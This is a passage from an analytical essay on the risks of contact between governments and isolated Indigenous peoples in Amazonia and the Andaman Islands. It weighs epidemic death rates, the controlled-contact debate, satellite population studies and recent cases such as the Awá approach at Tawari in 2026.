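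Jones doubts that Europeans had time to evolve much resistance, since he dates the arrival of smallpox and measles in Europe to the second or third century AD. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, put the first European infections much earlier, in the sixth century BC. The earlier date weakens his argument about timing but not his conclusion, because they also estimate that the two diseases kept killing about 30 per cent of the Europeans who caught them until vaccines arrived. Collen and colleagues consider it unresolved how much inherited susceptibility and social causes each contributed. Jones thinks the genetic contribution may never be known, because the populations had mixed for centuries before anyone could study them properly.

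Of the three explanations, the lack of earlier exposure has the best support. The evidence comes from the blood tests, from Iceland and from the Curanja village, where disease seems to have struck a community that was otherwise doing well. Social conditions probably explain much of the difference between one outbreak and another. Inherited weakness may have contributed, but it cannot explain why death rates fell over a few decades, much faster than protective genes could plausibly have spread. Jones may go too far when he suggests that these epidemics might have been caused only by the poverty and disruption behind epidemics everywhere, since poverty does not make every adult in a village ill in the same week. But his main point still holds, because a lack of antibodies explains why everybody fell ill much better than it explains how many of them died.

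### What care could change

The most direct evidence on that point comes from contacts in which people with similar genes and a similar lack of immunity received different care. Kim Hill, one of the three researchers on the 2015 study, reached several groups in Paraguay and Peru within weeks of their first peaceful contact. He and his colleagues describe four cases.

Two contacts with the Ache, forest people in Paraguay, went well. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists met a band of 25 Northern Ache. They injected antibiotics when colds turned into pneumonia, and they brought food to the sick. One person died. The following year a missionary family contacted another Ache group of 35 people, at Puerto Barra, and stayed. None of the 35 had died from contact by 2015, when the family was still looking after them.

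The other two began in much the same way. Catholic missionaries cared for an Ache community for a year, until 1975, and then went on holiday. Many people died while the missionaries were away. Among the Yora of Peru, whom outsiders contacted in the mid-1980s, foreign missionaries gave what Walker and colleagues call "great care" for up to six months. Dozens of people died within a few weeks after the missionaries left on furlough.

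The Yora case is especially informative because it compares the same people before and after the missionaries left. Their genes and history of exposure did not change when the missionaries left. A new infection may have arrived in those weeks, but if so, nobody was there to treat it. Hill concludes that a team can bring deaths close to zero if it treats people around the clock, supplies food and is prepared to stay for years or even decades.

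We cannot tell from these cases how often such care would succeed. The two good outcomes cover only 60 people, and the study presents them as success stories, not as a complete list of contacts with sustained care. At the median death rate of 18 per cent, about 11 of the 60 would have died, but only one did. However, the median comes from societies that had an epidemic, and a small band may have been lucky in which diseases reached it. The study also gives no population for the Yora and no exact count of their dead.

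Other evidence also suggests that a lack of medical care contributed to deaths after contact. One sertanista recalled that a colleague took five recently contacted Xikrin to the town of Altamira, in Pará, and they came back with influenza. The camp had no medicine, and when the sertanista went to Altamira to ask for some, his chief told him there was no money to buy it. Fifty-five Indigenous people died. In *O Sarampo entre sociedades indígenas brasileiras*, a review of measles epidemics among Brazil's Indigenous peoples, Coimbra likewise stressed that basic health services help prevent deaths.

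In the Xingu measles epidemic of 1954, 114 of the 654 people who caught the disease died, or 17 per cent, although doctors were treating people. There was no vaccine yet, and help came late. Vaccination programmes began to reverse the decline of Brazil's Indigenous population only from 1970.

By the 2010s Brazil had vaccines and a plan for contact. *Better alone than in bad company* reports that contacts in 2014, 2015 and 2019, in the states of Acre and Amazonas, led to no epidemics and no deaths. The methods it recommends address the causes of earlier deaths. Team members quarantine before they set out, wear masks for the first fourteen days and disinfect whatever they bring, since the gifts FUNAI left for the Panará may have carried influenza. Hunters and forest guides supply food the group already knows. After about two weeks, if all is well, the team starts vaccinating everyone, including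 adults, while interpreters explain what is happening.

Three contacts are too few to establish a new death rate, but they show that mass death is avoidable. Preventing it requires money and trained people who stay, which FUNAI has often lacked. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, nevertheless conclude that governments should plan contact with isolated groups that are not growing, a proposal many specialists reject.

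### What population recovery leaves out

Most peoples that survived the first years after contact then grew quickly. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil. Of these, 24 were counted at the time of contact and at least once more in the next twenty years. These populations fell by 43 per cent on average and reached their lowest point 8.6 years after contact. After that, growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year was typical, among the fastest rates on record for any human population.

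A people that lost 43 per cent of its population and then grew at 4 per cent a year would return to its size at contact in about 14 years. But that size was often already much reduced. For 22 peoples, Hamilton and colleagues found estimates made on average 45 years before contact, and these were 5.5 times as high as the numbers at contact. Recovering that loss too would take more than forty further years. The early estimates may be too high, but if they are roughly right, most of the decline came before official contact, when raids, flight and diseases passed on by neighbours were already killing people whom the state still counted as isolated.

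The rapid growth is partly a result of the epidemics, which tend to kill infants and the old and leave a population made up largely of adults of childbearing age. Some of the increase also came from immigration or from remnants of different groups joining together. A village that takes in the last survivors of its neighbours can therefore appear in a census to be recovering.

Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that peoples contacted later, or living closer to towns, grew faster after the crash. They measured growth among survivors, not deaths in epidemics, so their finding is consistent with the fall in death rates during the twentieth century. They also caution that better health care may have helped in ways their data could not detect.

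They then simulated what happens to groups of different sizes over the century after contact. The chance of dying out was 98 per cent for a group of two people and almost zero for groups of more than 500. Lower death rates at contact made the most difference for groups of about 15, which are too small to survive many deaths but large enough to recover if fewer people die. The simulation left out inbreeding, and the researchers are optimistic only if a group keeps enough land to feed itself as it grows.

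All 238 societies in the study had survived. About three-quarters of the societies that lived in Brazil when Europeans arrived no longer exist, and they have no censuses to analyse. The finding that most populations rebound within a decade therefore holds for societies that survived, but it cannot be used to estimate the odds for a group about to be contacted.

A rising population does not mean that people are living well. *Health and demography of native Amazonians* describes groups that lost customs limiting births as their culture broke down, so that very high fertility itself became a health problem. Censuses also do not record whether people still have their land, whether they speak their own language, or what the old people knew before they died. In 1981, seventeen years after the measles epidemic, the Hitnü had many children and few people over 20. Any fast-growing population has a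 roughly similar age structure, so the numbers alone cannot measure the epidemic's effect, but one survivor told the ethnographer that the epidemic was why there were no old people.

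## Would planned contact save more lives than isolation?

Planned contact might save lives in some groups, but only if a government keeps doctors, interpreters and food on site for years. No government has done this often enough to show that it reliably can. Walker and Hill (2015), two American anthropologists who also worked on the study of 117 epidemics, argued for trying it in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in the journal *Science*. They urged governments to replace the no-contact policy with controlled contact, which outsiders plan and start with medical staff, food and interpreters on site.

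Walker and Hill noted that isolated groups already run into loggers, miners and hunters from time to time, often violently, and that any such meeting can pass on an infection with no doctor nearby. Because the groups are small, inbreeding or an unlucky run of deaths could wipe out those who survive an epidemic. Walker and Hill doubted that governments could keep the invaders out, and reasoned that if lasting contact is coming anyway, planned contact is safer than accidental contact. They concluded that isolated populations are "not viable in the long term". They also thought that few groups would stay isolated if those groups knew that contact no longer meant massacre or slavery.

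According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, the plan required medical staff and interpreters who would stay for at least a year, enough food, and a reliable way to monitor people's health. A year may be too short, since one of the Ache communities that Walker and colleagues describe lost many people after a full year of care.

### Estimating population from space

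In 2016 Walker, Hill and a colleague used satellite images to test whether isolated groups were heading for extinction. Their method relied on forest gardeners' practice of felling and burning a patch of forest, growing crops on it for about three years, and then clearing another. A public dataset records where forest disappeared each year, in squares 30 metres across. The researchers drew boundaries around eight isolated groups in Brazil, Peru, Colombia and Ecuador. They added up the area each group had cleared in each year, over 10 to 14 years, and checked whether the yearly total was rising. To estimate population, they took three years of clearings as the land in use and assumed nine people to a hectare.

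Only one group was clearly large and growing. It lived in Acre, near Brazil's border with Peru, had about 50 hectares in use and probably numbered about 400 people. It was also the only group whose fires were detected by a coarser NASA sensor, which recorded 44. The other seven had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares each, which suggests fewer than 120 people per group. The smallest, a Waorani group in Ecuador, was clearing a little more each year, and the other six showed no clear trend. Walker and colleagues classed all seven as critically endangered and "teetering on extinction".

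They proposed that governments ask whether a group is growing and whether a contact would be well organised:

| | Group is growing | Group is not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Government can organise contact well | Leave alone and monitor from a distance | Make contact |
| Government cannot organise contact well | Leave alone and monitor from a distance | Improve protection and the contact plan |

The table recommends contact in only one of its four boxes, so it is more cautious than the editorial. FUNAI's shortage of specialised field teams would probably have put Brazil in the bottom row. By the table's rule, Brazil should have improved its protection and planning before attempting contact.

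The rule also requires a government to know whether a group is growing, which is hard to detect by satellite when the group is small. A group that clears one hectare a year appears in the data as about 11 squares. The researchers discarded every patch of a single square as a probable error, which removed 364 of the 806 patches. If the group grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be 29 per cent larger after 13 years and would clear about three more squares a year. Clouds, fallen trees or one large new garden could easily hide that difference. For the smallest groups, "not growing" therefore means only that the researchers could not detect growth.

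The method doesn't work for hunter-gatherer groups such as the Mashco Piro, because they clear too little forest. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that some groups might have given up gardening under pressure or a few families might have moved outside the boundaries, but they thought neither would change the overall result.

The study followed no contacted groups for comparison, so even perfect counts of isolated groups would not show that contact is better for them. The censuses that Hamilton and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison. Suppose an isolated group stays at 100 people. If a group of the same size were contacted and followed the average course, it would fall to 57 in about nine years. If it then grew by 3 to 4 per cent a year, it would pass 100 again 23 to 28 years after contact. Contact would therefore look worse for a generation and better afterwards. But the censuses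 cover only societies that survived, and the later growth consists of people born after the others had died.

The 2016 study also seems inconsistent about how small a group can be and still survive. It gives contacted groups of 30 to 50 people reasonable prospects of long-term survival, yet it treats isolated groups of up to 120 as close to extinction. The researchers explain the difference by saying that isolated groups face armed invaders and often have no friendly villages nearby where they can find marriage partners. Both dangers are real, but a government could reduce the first by removing the invaders.

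### What happened to the groups afterwards

The most alarming case in the 2016 study was a Yanomami village in northern Brazil that its people had abandoned in late 2014. Gold miners were working nearby, and the researchers did not know whether anyone was still alive. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) reported that the group had moved 13 kilometres and planted large gardens. Its ring-shaped communal house had 17 sections, up from 16. In 2020 the group moved again and built two houses with 23 sections in total. The group still had fewer than 100 people, and miners had reportedly killed some of its members.

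The large group in Acre had grown to between 500 and 1,000 people. Walker and colleagues called its success "tentative empirical support" for no-contact policies, although the 2016 study, also led by Walker, had called leaving groups alone "misguided". They still thought the smaller, unconnected groups were in serious danger. One village on the Peruvian side of the border, probably of fewer than 50 people, had shown no sign of clearing or burning for five years. Its people may have moved, stopped gardening or died.

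The group's cleared land grew by 17 per cent a year from 2015, much faster than any human population can grow through births. If the number of people had kept pace, 400 would have become about 1,400 in eight years, well above the researchers' estimate. They suggest that steel tools let each person clear more forest. Cleared land is therefore a poor measure of population growth, even for a group large enough to see clearly. A small group with better axes could also lose people without clearing less land.

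FUNAI has also reported population growth in the Massaco territory in Rondônia. In February 2024 one of its automatic cameras photographed nine men there, aged about 20 to 40, according to Mongabay's *Calls for protection as new images emerge of uncontacted Amazonian tribe* (2025). A sighting of nine men can't confirm a population estimate, but FUNAI also had years of satellite images and other indirect evidence. Euronews (2024) reported that the agency believes the group has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250 people. L'Indipendente's *Brasile* (2024) puts the earlier figure at about 100 and mentions simple toys, a sign of children in the villages.

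The Massaco group grew from 100 people to between 200 and 250 in about three decades, or 2 to 3 per cent a year. That is a little slower than the usual recovery after contact, but the group grew without first losing almost half its people. It moves its villages with the seasons, so a study of gardens might well have missed the increase.

FUNAI does give the Massaco group some help, periodically leaving metal tools near the cameras so that people will not enter farms or logging camps to take them. Attraction fronts once left the same kinds of tools to draw people into contact. The group's growth is therefore evidence for isolation on guarded land with some supplies from the state, and is only weak evidence about groups that the state ignores. Growth may also create a new risk, since a larger group may have to travel farther for water and game and meet outsiders on the way.

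Other isolated groups have shrunk. Survival International believes that the Kawahiva fell by half in 30 years, to fewer than three dozen people. The man known as Tanaru, the last of his people, died in 2022 after living alone for decades. Officials responsible for protecting isolated groups may never learn of some deaths. In *Antes sós do que mal acompanhados*, the Brazilian health workers' essay on contact and disease, Rodrigues, Albertoni and Mendonça (2020) write that members of one group told them of deaths among their people after coming out of the forest in Acre in 2014. The group members said that several had been shot and others had died of illnesses with fever, coughing and chest pain.

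Evidence since 2016 shows that large isolated groups on protected land can grow quickly, which refutes the general claim that isolated groups cannot survive. Survival is much less certain for a band of 20 or 40 people surrounded by loggers, and groups that died out unseen are missing from every study.

### Could a government deliver the care?

FUNAI rejected controlled contact in a 2016 open letter signed by 18 of its specialists. "There is never absolute control in contact situations," they wrote, according to Jo Griffin of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Brazzil's *Brazil Scolds American Scientists for Calling for Forced Contact with Amazon Indians* reports that the specialists thought this applied even to teams with all the resources they needed. The deaths among the Arara after a well-equipped expedition support this view. The specialists also noted that isolated populations were growing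 in several parts of the Amazon.

Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* says that contact by outsiders is "always fatal" and that the editorial's examples were catastrophes. That claim holds for the Yora of Peru, but it is too strong as a general rule, since nobody at Puerto Barra died from contact. Survival had a better example in June 2015, when two recently contacted Awá women in Brazil were critically ill with tuberculosis, even though Brazil had more experience of contact than any other country.

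The critics' best argument is that the team has to stay even when budgets fall or a new president takes office, because the dangerous infection may arrive years after contact. In *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (2015), the journalist David Hill asked why anyone would expect this of Peru, which was already failing to provide adequate care for recently contacted peoples. He reports that almost half the Yora died within six months of contact, and that about a quarter of another people, the Chitonahua, have died since the 1990s.

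The critics also feared that companies would use controlled contact to gain access to the land. Feather (2015) warned in *Isolated tribes*, a letter to Science, that oil companies, loggers and governments were "desperate to promote contact". He cited the reserve Peru had created for the Yora and other peoples. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* reports that the government had opened about a third of the reserve to gas extraction. Three wells were operating there, and in January 2014 the government approved 21 more. Feather argued that if this could happen under a policy of leaving people alone, a policy that encouraged contact would protect them even less.

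Brazil's history supports him, since attraction fronts routinely cleared the way for roads and dams. A planned contact in a forest with valuable timber would attract the same interests, whatever the doctors intended. Indigenous organisations, several of which work near isolated groups, were among the strongest opponents of the proposal. A group of Peruvian federations called it "arrogant and irresponsible". Olímpio Guajajara, whose people share a forest with isolated Awá, said the proposal would lead to "another genocide".

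Walker and Hill knew that economic interests threatened these groups. In the 2016 study, they and their colleague wrote that a government should secure a group's land immediately after contact, and that the group's rights would then be easier to defend. This is partly right. Contacted people can give evidence in court, organise patrols and speak to journalists, while a Peruvian president could dismiss isolated people as an invention. But the Parakanã and the Panará were in contact with the state when it moved them off their land. Contact can also remove the legal reason for keeping outsiders off a group's land.

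David Hill also questioned how often accidents lead to lasting contact. He counted five lasting contacts with previously isolated groups in Peru over about 30 years. Missionaries, loggers or energy companies had deliberately sought four of them. In one, Shell flew over Yora land and shouted at people through a megaphone. The fifth, with the Txapanawa in 2014, might have begun with an accidental encounter, though it probably followed an attack by drug traffickers.

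Governments can more easily stop a company that needs a permit than an armed gang hidden in the forest. Much of the danger that Walker and Hill treated as inevitable may therefore result from decisions that officials could change. Peru had already changed some of them. By 2015 it had five reserves covering 2.8 million hectares and had cancelled the oil and gas concessions that overlapped four of them. Indigenous federations and their allies had won most of these changes, often from a reluctant government that had left another five proposed reserves waiting for years.

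### How likely must an accident be?

An illustrative calculation shows how much the answer depends on the quality of care. Suppose a government compares two policies for a group of 100 people over 20 years. Planned contact now would kill 10 people, the share the epidemic model predicts for a contact in 2015. If the government leaves the group alone, there is a chance p each year of an accidental contact that would kill 25 people, the average share in the recorded outbreaks.

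The chance of avoiding an accident in one year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding one for all 20 years is (1 − p)^20. The expected number of deaths without planned contact is therefore:

25 × [1 − (1 − p)^20]

Planned contact saves lives if this figure is above 10, which means the chance of an accident within 20 years must be above 10/25, or 40 per cent. This corresponds to a yearly chance, p, of about 2.5 per cent, found by solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.6. If planned contact killed only 1.7 people, the rate in the two successful Ache cases, a yearly chance of about 0.35 per cent would be enough.

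| Deaths from planned contact | Deaths from accidental contact | Yearly chance of an accident above which planned contact saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 25 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 25 | 7.7% |
| 25 | 25 | None |
| 10 | 50 | 1.1% |

A government cannot know in advance which row will apply. Suppose two out of three planned contacts go as well as the successful Ache cases, and the third goes as badly as an accidental contact because the money runs out. The average is then about 9.5 deaths, close to the second row, so a few failures are enough to cancel most of the benefit of excellent care elsewhere.

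In Peru, there were five contacts among about 20 isolated groups over 30 years. That is roughly 0.8 per cent per group per year, which falls between the thresholds of 0.35 and 2.5 per cent. At that rate, planned contact would save lives with the best care, but would lead to more deaths than isolation with the care the epidemic model predicts. One of the five contacts may have been an accident. If a government could prevent the others by stopping missionaries and companies from seeking contact, the rate would fall to about 0.17 per cent, below every threshold in the table.

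These rates are averages over very different situations. A group deep inside a large reserve may face almost no risk, while a band living next to a logging road may face far more than 2.5 per cent a year. Isolated groups in South America range from a single survivor to sizeable peoples who trade or fight with their neighbours (Amorim, 2016). The calculation therefore cannot justify one rule for all of them.

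The calculation also omits people whom invaders kill or infect without any lasting contact, so it understates the risk of isolation. It understates the risk of planned contact too, because it leaves out later epidemics and the loss of land. It gives no value to the medical care that people might receive for decades, or to the language and way of life that they might lose. The anthropologist John Bodley, whose letter appeared beside Feather's, noted that contact could mean "joining the ranks of the global poor". Finally, the calculation doesn't allow for changes in other people's behaviour. If governments accept contact as a way of protecting isolated groups, loggers and missionaries may seek it more often, which would raise the risk for every group that the state has left alone.

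If the period is 50 years instead of 20, the threshold in the second row falls from 2.5 to about 1 per cent, because an accident has more time to happen. This favours Walker and Hill, who expect contact sooner or later. But contact cannot be reversed, and a government that waits can still make contact in ten years, perhaps with better medicine and a better team. That is a reason to wait even when the two policies would save the same number of lives.

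The calculation also assumes that a government must either make contact or do nothing. Glenn Shepard, the anthropologist who dated the rubber boom, called the choice between forced contact and no contact a "false dichotomy". In a 2017 essay that he translated on his blog, Ethnoground, he argued that roads, loggers and the groups' growing curiosity were bringing isolated peoples and outsiders closer together. He wrote that a naive policy of leaving them alone had become an "act of neglect", and that governments needed new rules for contacts that were about to happen.

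Brazil's policy already allows contact when a group's survival is at risk. Governments can also vaccinate neighbouring villages, remove invaders and train a medical team that is ready to leave at once. Such a team would have been useful in November 2026, when the isolated Awá came out of the forest in search of food, according to Outlook India's *From Hunting In Forests To Seeking Food* (2026).

Keeping doctors on standby weakens the case for planned contact, because they can reduce deaths after accidental contact. If they cut those deaths from 25 to 10, a planned contact that also killed 10 people would save no lives, however likely accidental contact was. The doctors would still have to reach the group in time, and they could not help people who died in places where nobody knew they lived.

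## What happens when the separation breaks down?

The separation can break down when outsiders enter the land of isolated people, or when isolated people leave it and walk into somebody's village. Governments tend to treat the first as a police matter and the second as a medical one, but isolated people often come out because of intruders.

### How outsiders get in

The Week's *The world's uncontacted peoples under threat* describes resource extraction as by far the biggest danger to these groups. Survival International's 2025 survey found that logging threatens nearly two-thirds of them, mining about 40 per cent and agribusiness about 20 per cent. The shares overlap, since miners and ranchers can use roads cut by loggers.

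The Arariboia territory in Maranhão shows how hard it is to keep loggers out. National Geographic (2019) reported that 120 Guajajara volunteers, called the Forest Guardians, patrol it. They have burned logging trucks and seized chainsaws and guns. The territory covers 1,600 square miles, or about 4,100 square kilometres, so each volunteer would have 34 square kilometres to watch even if all of them were always on patrol. A circle with the same area as the territory would have a boundary almost 230 kilometres long, and the real boundary is longer.

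The work is also dangerous. On 1 November 2019, five gunmen ambushed two Guardians who were on a hunting trip. They killed one with a shotgun at close range, and the other ran for miles through the forest with wounds in his arm and back. Attackers had killed Guardians before, but never in an ambush inside the reserve.

Missionaries seeking converts threaten about one uncontacted group in six, according to The Week. They can also spread their message without visiting. In 2025 The Guardian and the Brazilian newspaper O Globo reported that solar-powered players with recorded Bible messages had turned up among the Korubo in the Javari Valley, where some Korubo are still isolated.

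Drug traffickers want routes and hidden airstrips, and they may be better armed than the guards. In 2011 armed men, probably traffickers from Peru, overran a FUNAI post on the upper Envira river in Acre. FUNAI abandoned the post and had not reopened it three years later, when an isolated group came out of the forest in the same region.

Some outsiders enter with a permit, or hope to get one. In December 2025 the Centro de Trabalho Indigenista, a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, reported that Indigenous organisations in Peru had accused members of parliament of denying that isolated peoples exist, and had called this part of a "campaign of extermination" (CTI, 2025). AIDESEP, the main federation of Peru's Amazonian peoples, published new aerial images as proof that isolated peoples exist. It also asked foreign governments to stop climate payments to Peru's forestry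 sector until the state recognises these peoples' rights.

The same bulletin included a campaigner's warning that half of the world's 196 uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years. This is a forecast rather than a measured trend. It cannot apply evenly, because the groups in Acre and Massaco have grown. It is more plausible for small groups with loggers or miners already on their land.

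Removing intruders works only while someone stays to keep them out. Brazil expelled tens of thousands of gold miners from Yanomami land in the early 1990s. By the start of 2023, an estimated 20,000 were there again, and the government had to send police and soldiers back in. In the Javari Valley, illegal fishing led to the murders in June 2022 of the British journalist Dom Phillips and of Bruno Pereira, who had once run FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples. A protection plan for the valley now brings together two departments of the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples and FUNAI. The ministry's *Segundo Relatório de Execução do Plano de Proteção Territorial* (2025) covers three years of enforcement there, including by the state's military police.

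### Three groups that came out

Since the late 1990s, three groups have come out of the forest under very different pressures and with very different help available.

| People and date | Circumstances | Help at hand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarawa, India, from 1997 | A road through their forest, poachers, and years of gifts from officials | Hospitals within reach | Measles outbreaks, but a growing population |
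| Txapanawa, Brazil, June 2014 | Reported killings and disease | A FUNAI team, and a doctor after six days | Illness, then recovery |
| Awá, Brazil, November 2026 | Loggers and hunters on their land; the immediate reason is unknown | A staffed post, a contingency plan, and health workers by the next day | The group went back to the forest and has reappeared since |

### The Jarawa and the road

The Jarawa are hunter-gatherers who live in the western forests of South and Middle Andaman, two Indian islands in the Bay of Bengal. For more than a century they shot arrows at people who came into their forest. From 1974 Indian officials landed on their coast with coconuts, bananas and cloth, much as Brazil's attraction fronts left axes on trails. In the same decade, workers were building the Andaman Trunk Road through Jarawa land to connect the settlements to its north and south.

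In 1996, villagers found a young Jarawa man named Enmei with a broken leg. Doctors in Port Blair, the islands' capital, treated him for several months, and then he went home. In October 1997, Enmei and other Jarawa began walking into settlements unarmed and in daylight.

Nobody has settled why the Jarawa came. Enmei may have told the others that the settlers had food and medicine and would not hurt them. The officials' gifts had already given the Jarawa a taste for outsiders' goods, and poachers were taking the wild pigs and fish they lived on. Of the three groups, the Jarawa are the most likely to have come partly out of curiosity, although they were under pressure too.

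Measles broke out among the Jarawa in 1999 and again in 2006. Many went to hospital, some with pneumonia. India's census counted 240 Jarawa in 2001 and 380 in 2011. Better counting may explain part of the increase, and the figures don't show how many people died in 1999, but they rule out a collapse like that of the Panará. The road that exposed the Jarawa to infection also put them within a few hours of a hospital. Few groups in the Amazon have been that close to one.

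The visits forced the government to decide what it wanted for the Jarawa. Officials had long assumed that the Jarawa would eventually settle down and join Indian society, and in 1999 a lawyer went to court to make the administration speed this up. The court appointed a committee of experts instead. The policy that followed in December 2004 promised the Jarawa as much autonomy as possible and kept intervention to a minimum. It ruled out bringing them into the mainstream against their will, though doctors would still treat them.

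The policy left the road open, even though India's Supreme Court had ordered the administration in 2002 to close the stretch through the reserve. The administration kept running traffic in escorted convoys, and some of the passengers were tourists who had come to look at the Jarawa. In January 2012 The Observer, a British newspaper, published video of Jarawa women dancing for visitors in exchange for food.

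The Jarawa still live mainly in their forest, nearly thirty years after they first walked into the settlements. They wanted some dealings with their neighbours but did not necessarily want to live like them. Medical care kept them alive, and the 2004 policy gave them a say in how they lived, but neither protected them from people who treated them as an exhibit.

### The Txapanawa and the six-day wait

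In late June 2014, a group of young men from the Txapanawa, whom officials also call the Xinane, came out of the forest near Simpatia, a village in Acre close to the Peruvian border. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How Europeans Brought Sickness to the New World* (2015), they eventually entered the village and took some clothes and metal tools, but were mostly peaceful.

A day later, a FUNAI team noticed that the visitors were coughing and looked ill. A doctor flew in six days after that. He treated them for what turned out to be a fairly mild virus, and they recovered.

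They were lucky that the virus was not more dangerous. In six days, pneumonia can kill someone, or frightened people can carry an infection home, as some of the Arara did. Respiratory viruses usually take one to several days to produce a cough, so the men may have caught theirs before they entered the village. If so, a doctor waiting in Simpatia could have treated the infection sooner but not prevented it. FUNAI officials themselves said they needed the resources for competent and skilled interventions.

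Zé Correia, a Jaminawa interpreter whose language is related to that of the Txapanawa, said they told him they had come because outsiders in Peru had shot most of their old people and burned their houses. This agrees with the Brazilian health workers' account of shootings and fevers, and with David Hill's suspicion of drug traffickers. These accounts may all come from the same few witnesses, and no investigation has identified the killers. Still, the witnesses were survivors describing the deaths of their own people, and traffickers had been active in the area since at least 2011.

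On that evidence, the Txapanawa had already suffered violence and disease, the two main dangers of contact, while officials still classed them as isolated. Walking into Simpatia gave them access to a doctor for the first time. They later settled near a FUNAI base, so the approach did lead to lasting contact, but they had to choose between strangers who might help them and others who had shot at them.

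### The Awá at Tawari

The approach at Tawari in November 2026 was less sudden than the first headlines suggested. Servindi reports a brief sighting the day before, on Sunday 15 November. Brazil had set up an emergency coordination group in 2025, when fires threatened the forest and isolated Awá were coming close to other people. EconoTimes' *Brazil Coordinates Response After Awá Approach in Maranhão* (2026) adds that in September 2025 FUNAI pulled fire crews back from parts of Arariboia because they might meet isolated people. EconoTimes is a minor outlet citing its own earlier coverage, so this detail needs confirmation. If it is right, the no-contact rule reduced fire protection for the forest the Awá live on.

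Accounts of the Monday differ in small ways. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples reported around 20 people and called its information preliminary. Olímpio Guajajara, who leads the Forest Guardians' association, counted about 15. Survival International says the Awá asked a government team for yams, while other reports say the villagers offered food. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) describes footage of adults and children among dense vegetation, some with bows and arrows. Reuters could not verify the footage's date or location, but found no copy online from before 17 November.

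The state responded quickly, with FUNAI staff and Indigenous health workers in the area by Tuesday. Imirante's *Aproximação de indígenas isolados mobiliza equipes de saúde no Maranhão; entenda* (2026) reported that ten health workers were monitoring the territory by Friday. The Guardians restricted movement through it to reduce the risk of infection. Nobody announced a plan to follow the Awá into the forest, and FUNAI said in Reuters' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026) that the state was still not seeking contact.

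The medical response took about a day, compared with about a week in 2014. A staffed post stood where the Awá came out, whereas FUNAI had abandoned its post on the Envira. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Arariboia is much easier to reach than the border forests of Acre. Even a fast response can miss an infection, because measles takes roughly ten days to two weeks to produce a rash. If anyone caught it at Tawari, the first signs would have appeared around the end of November, probably deep in the forest and out of the health workers' sight.

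Nobody outside the group knows why it came. Olímpio thinks the Awá were looking for food or support, but the two peoples speak different languages and had trouble understanding each other. "We were avoiding contact with them," he said in Diário do Centro do Mundo's *"A gente estava evitando o contato", diz líder Guajajara* (2026), adding that unfortunately the Awá had felt obliged to come. Survival International also suspects pressure from intruders, and told Reuters that the Awá had not made a similar approach for some decades.

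Hunger is a reasonable guess, given what has happened to the forest. National Geographic reported that game was vanishing from Arariboia, fish and birds were dying off, and the lakes feeding its rivers were drying up. An Awá man named To'o told Survival as early as 2002 that hunters had to go farther every day to find animals. Dry, logged forest also burns more easily, and fires kill the game or drive it away. But this evidence covers the region over two decades, and a bad season, an illness in the group or a quarrel with other Awá could also have brought these people to Tawari that week.

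Villagers saw the group near their communities again on 17 November. Rao (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, that members had kept appearing in the days after the first encounter. Repeated visits could mean that the Awá want a relationship with their neighbours, or only that they are still short of food.

### The Sentinelese and the sea

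Separation has held much better on North Sentinel Island, in the same archipelago as the Jarawa's forest. The Sentinelese, perhaps 50 to 200 people, live on about 60 square kilometres of land ringed by a reef. Arariboia is nearly 70 times as large. An intruder needs a boat, which patrols can see, and the islanders have usually met boats with arrows. The island has no logging roads, mines or cattle ranches.

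The Sentinelese have good reason to fear visitors. In 1880 Maurice Portman, a British colonial officer, took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair. All of them soon fell ill, and the couple died. Portman sent the children back with presents, and they may have carried the infection home.

India tried a gentler version of the same approach. From 1967, officials and anthropologists occasionally visited the island and left coconuts, metal pots and other gifts. The islanders often took them and then waved the visitors away or shot at them. In January 1991, some of them waded out and accepted coconuts by hand for the first time. A Brazilian attraction front in the 1970s would have counted that as success and started planning a settlement. India instead wound the visits down during the 1990s, because officials feared disease and knew what had happened to other Andaman peoples.

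The remaining ban depends partly on the islanders to enforce it. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In November 2018 John Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him close to the island at night and went ashore to preach. The Sentinelese killed him. Police arrested people who had helped him but never recovered his body. Anthropologists had urged them not to try, because a landing could have caused more deaths, among both islanders and police.

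On 29 March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, aged 24, crossed by inflatable boat and spent a few minutes on the beach. He left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, collected some sand and filmed himself. He apparently met nobody, but that was luck and had little to do with the patrols, since police did not arrest him until two days later.

North Sentinel is the strongest case for exclusion, but even there a determined person can get past the sea, a legal ban and armed inhabitants. The coast guard can reduce the number of attempts, but each one could bring influenza. An outbreak there would also be the hardest to treat, because the islanders have no doctor and would probably not let one land, and a medical team could not learn in time that anyone was ill.

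The success of India's ban is a poor guide to what would work in the Amazon. The Awá have bows too, but they cannot watch 230 kilometres of forest edge, and the men who enter have guns. A government that copied the ban without providing guards would give the Awá a legal right to refuse contact that they could not enforce.

### What an approach says about a group's wishes

Supporters of contact, such as Walker and Hill, can point to these arrivals as evidence that isolated groups want contact. In 1987, FUNAI's contact specialists interpreted such arrivals as a sign of distress.

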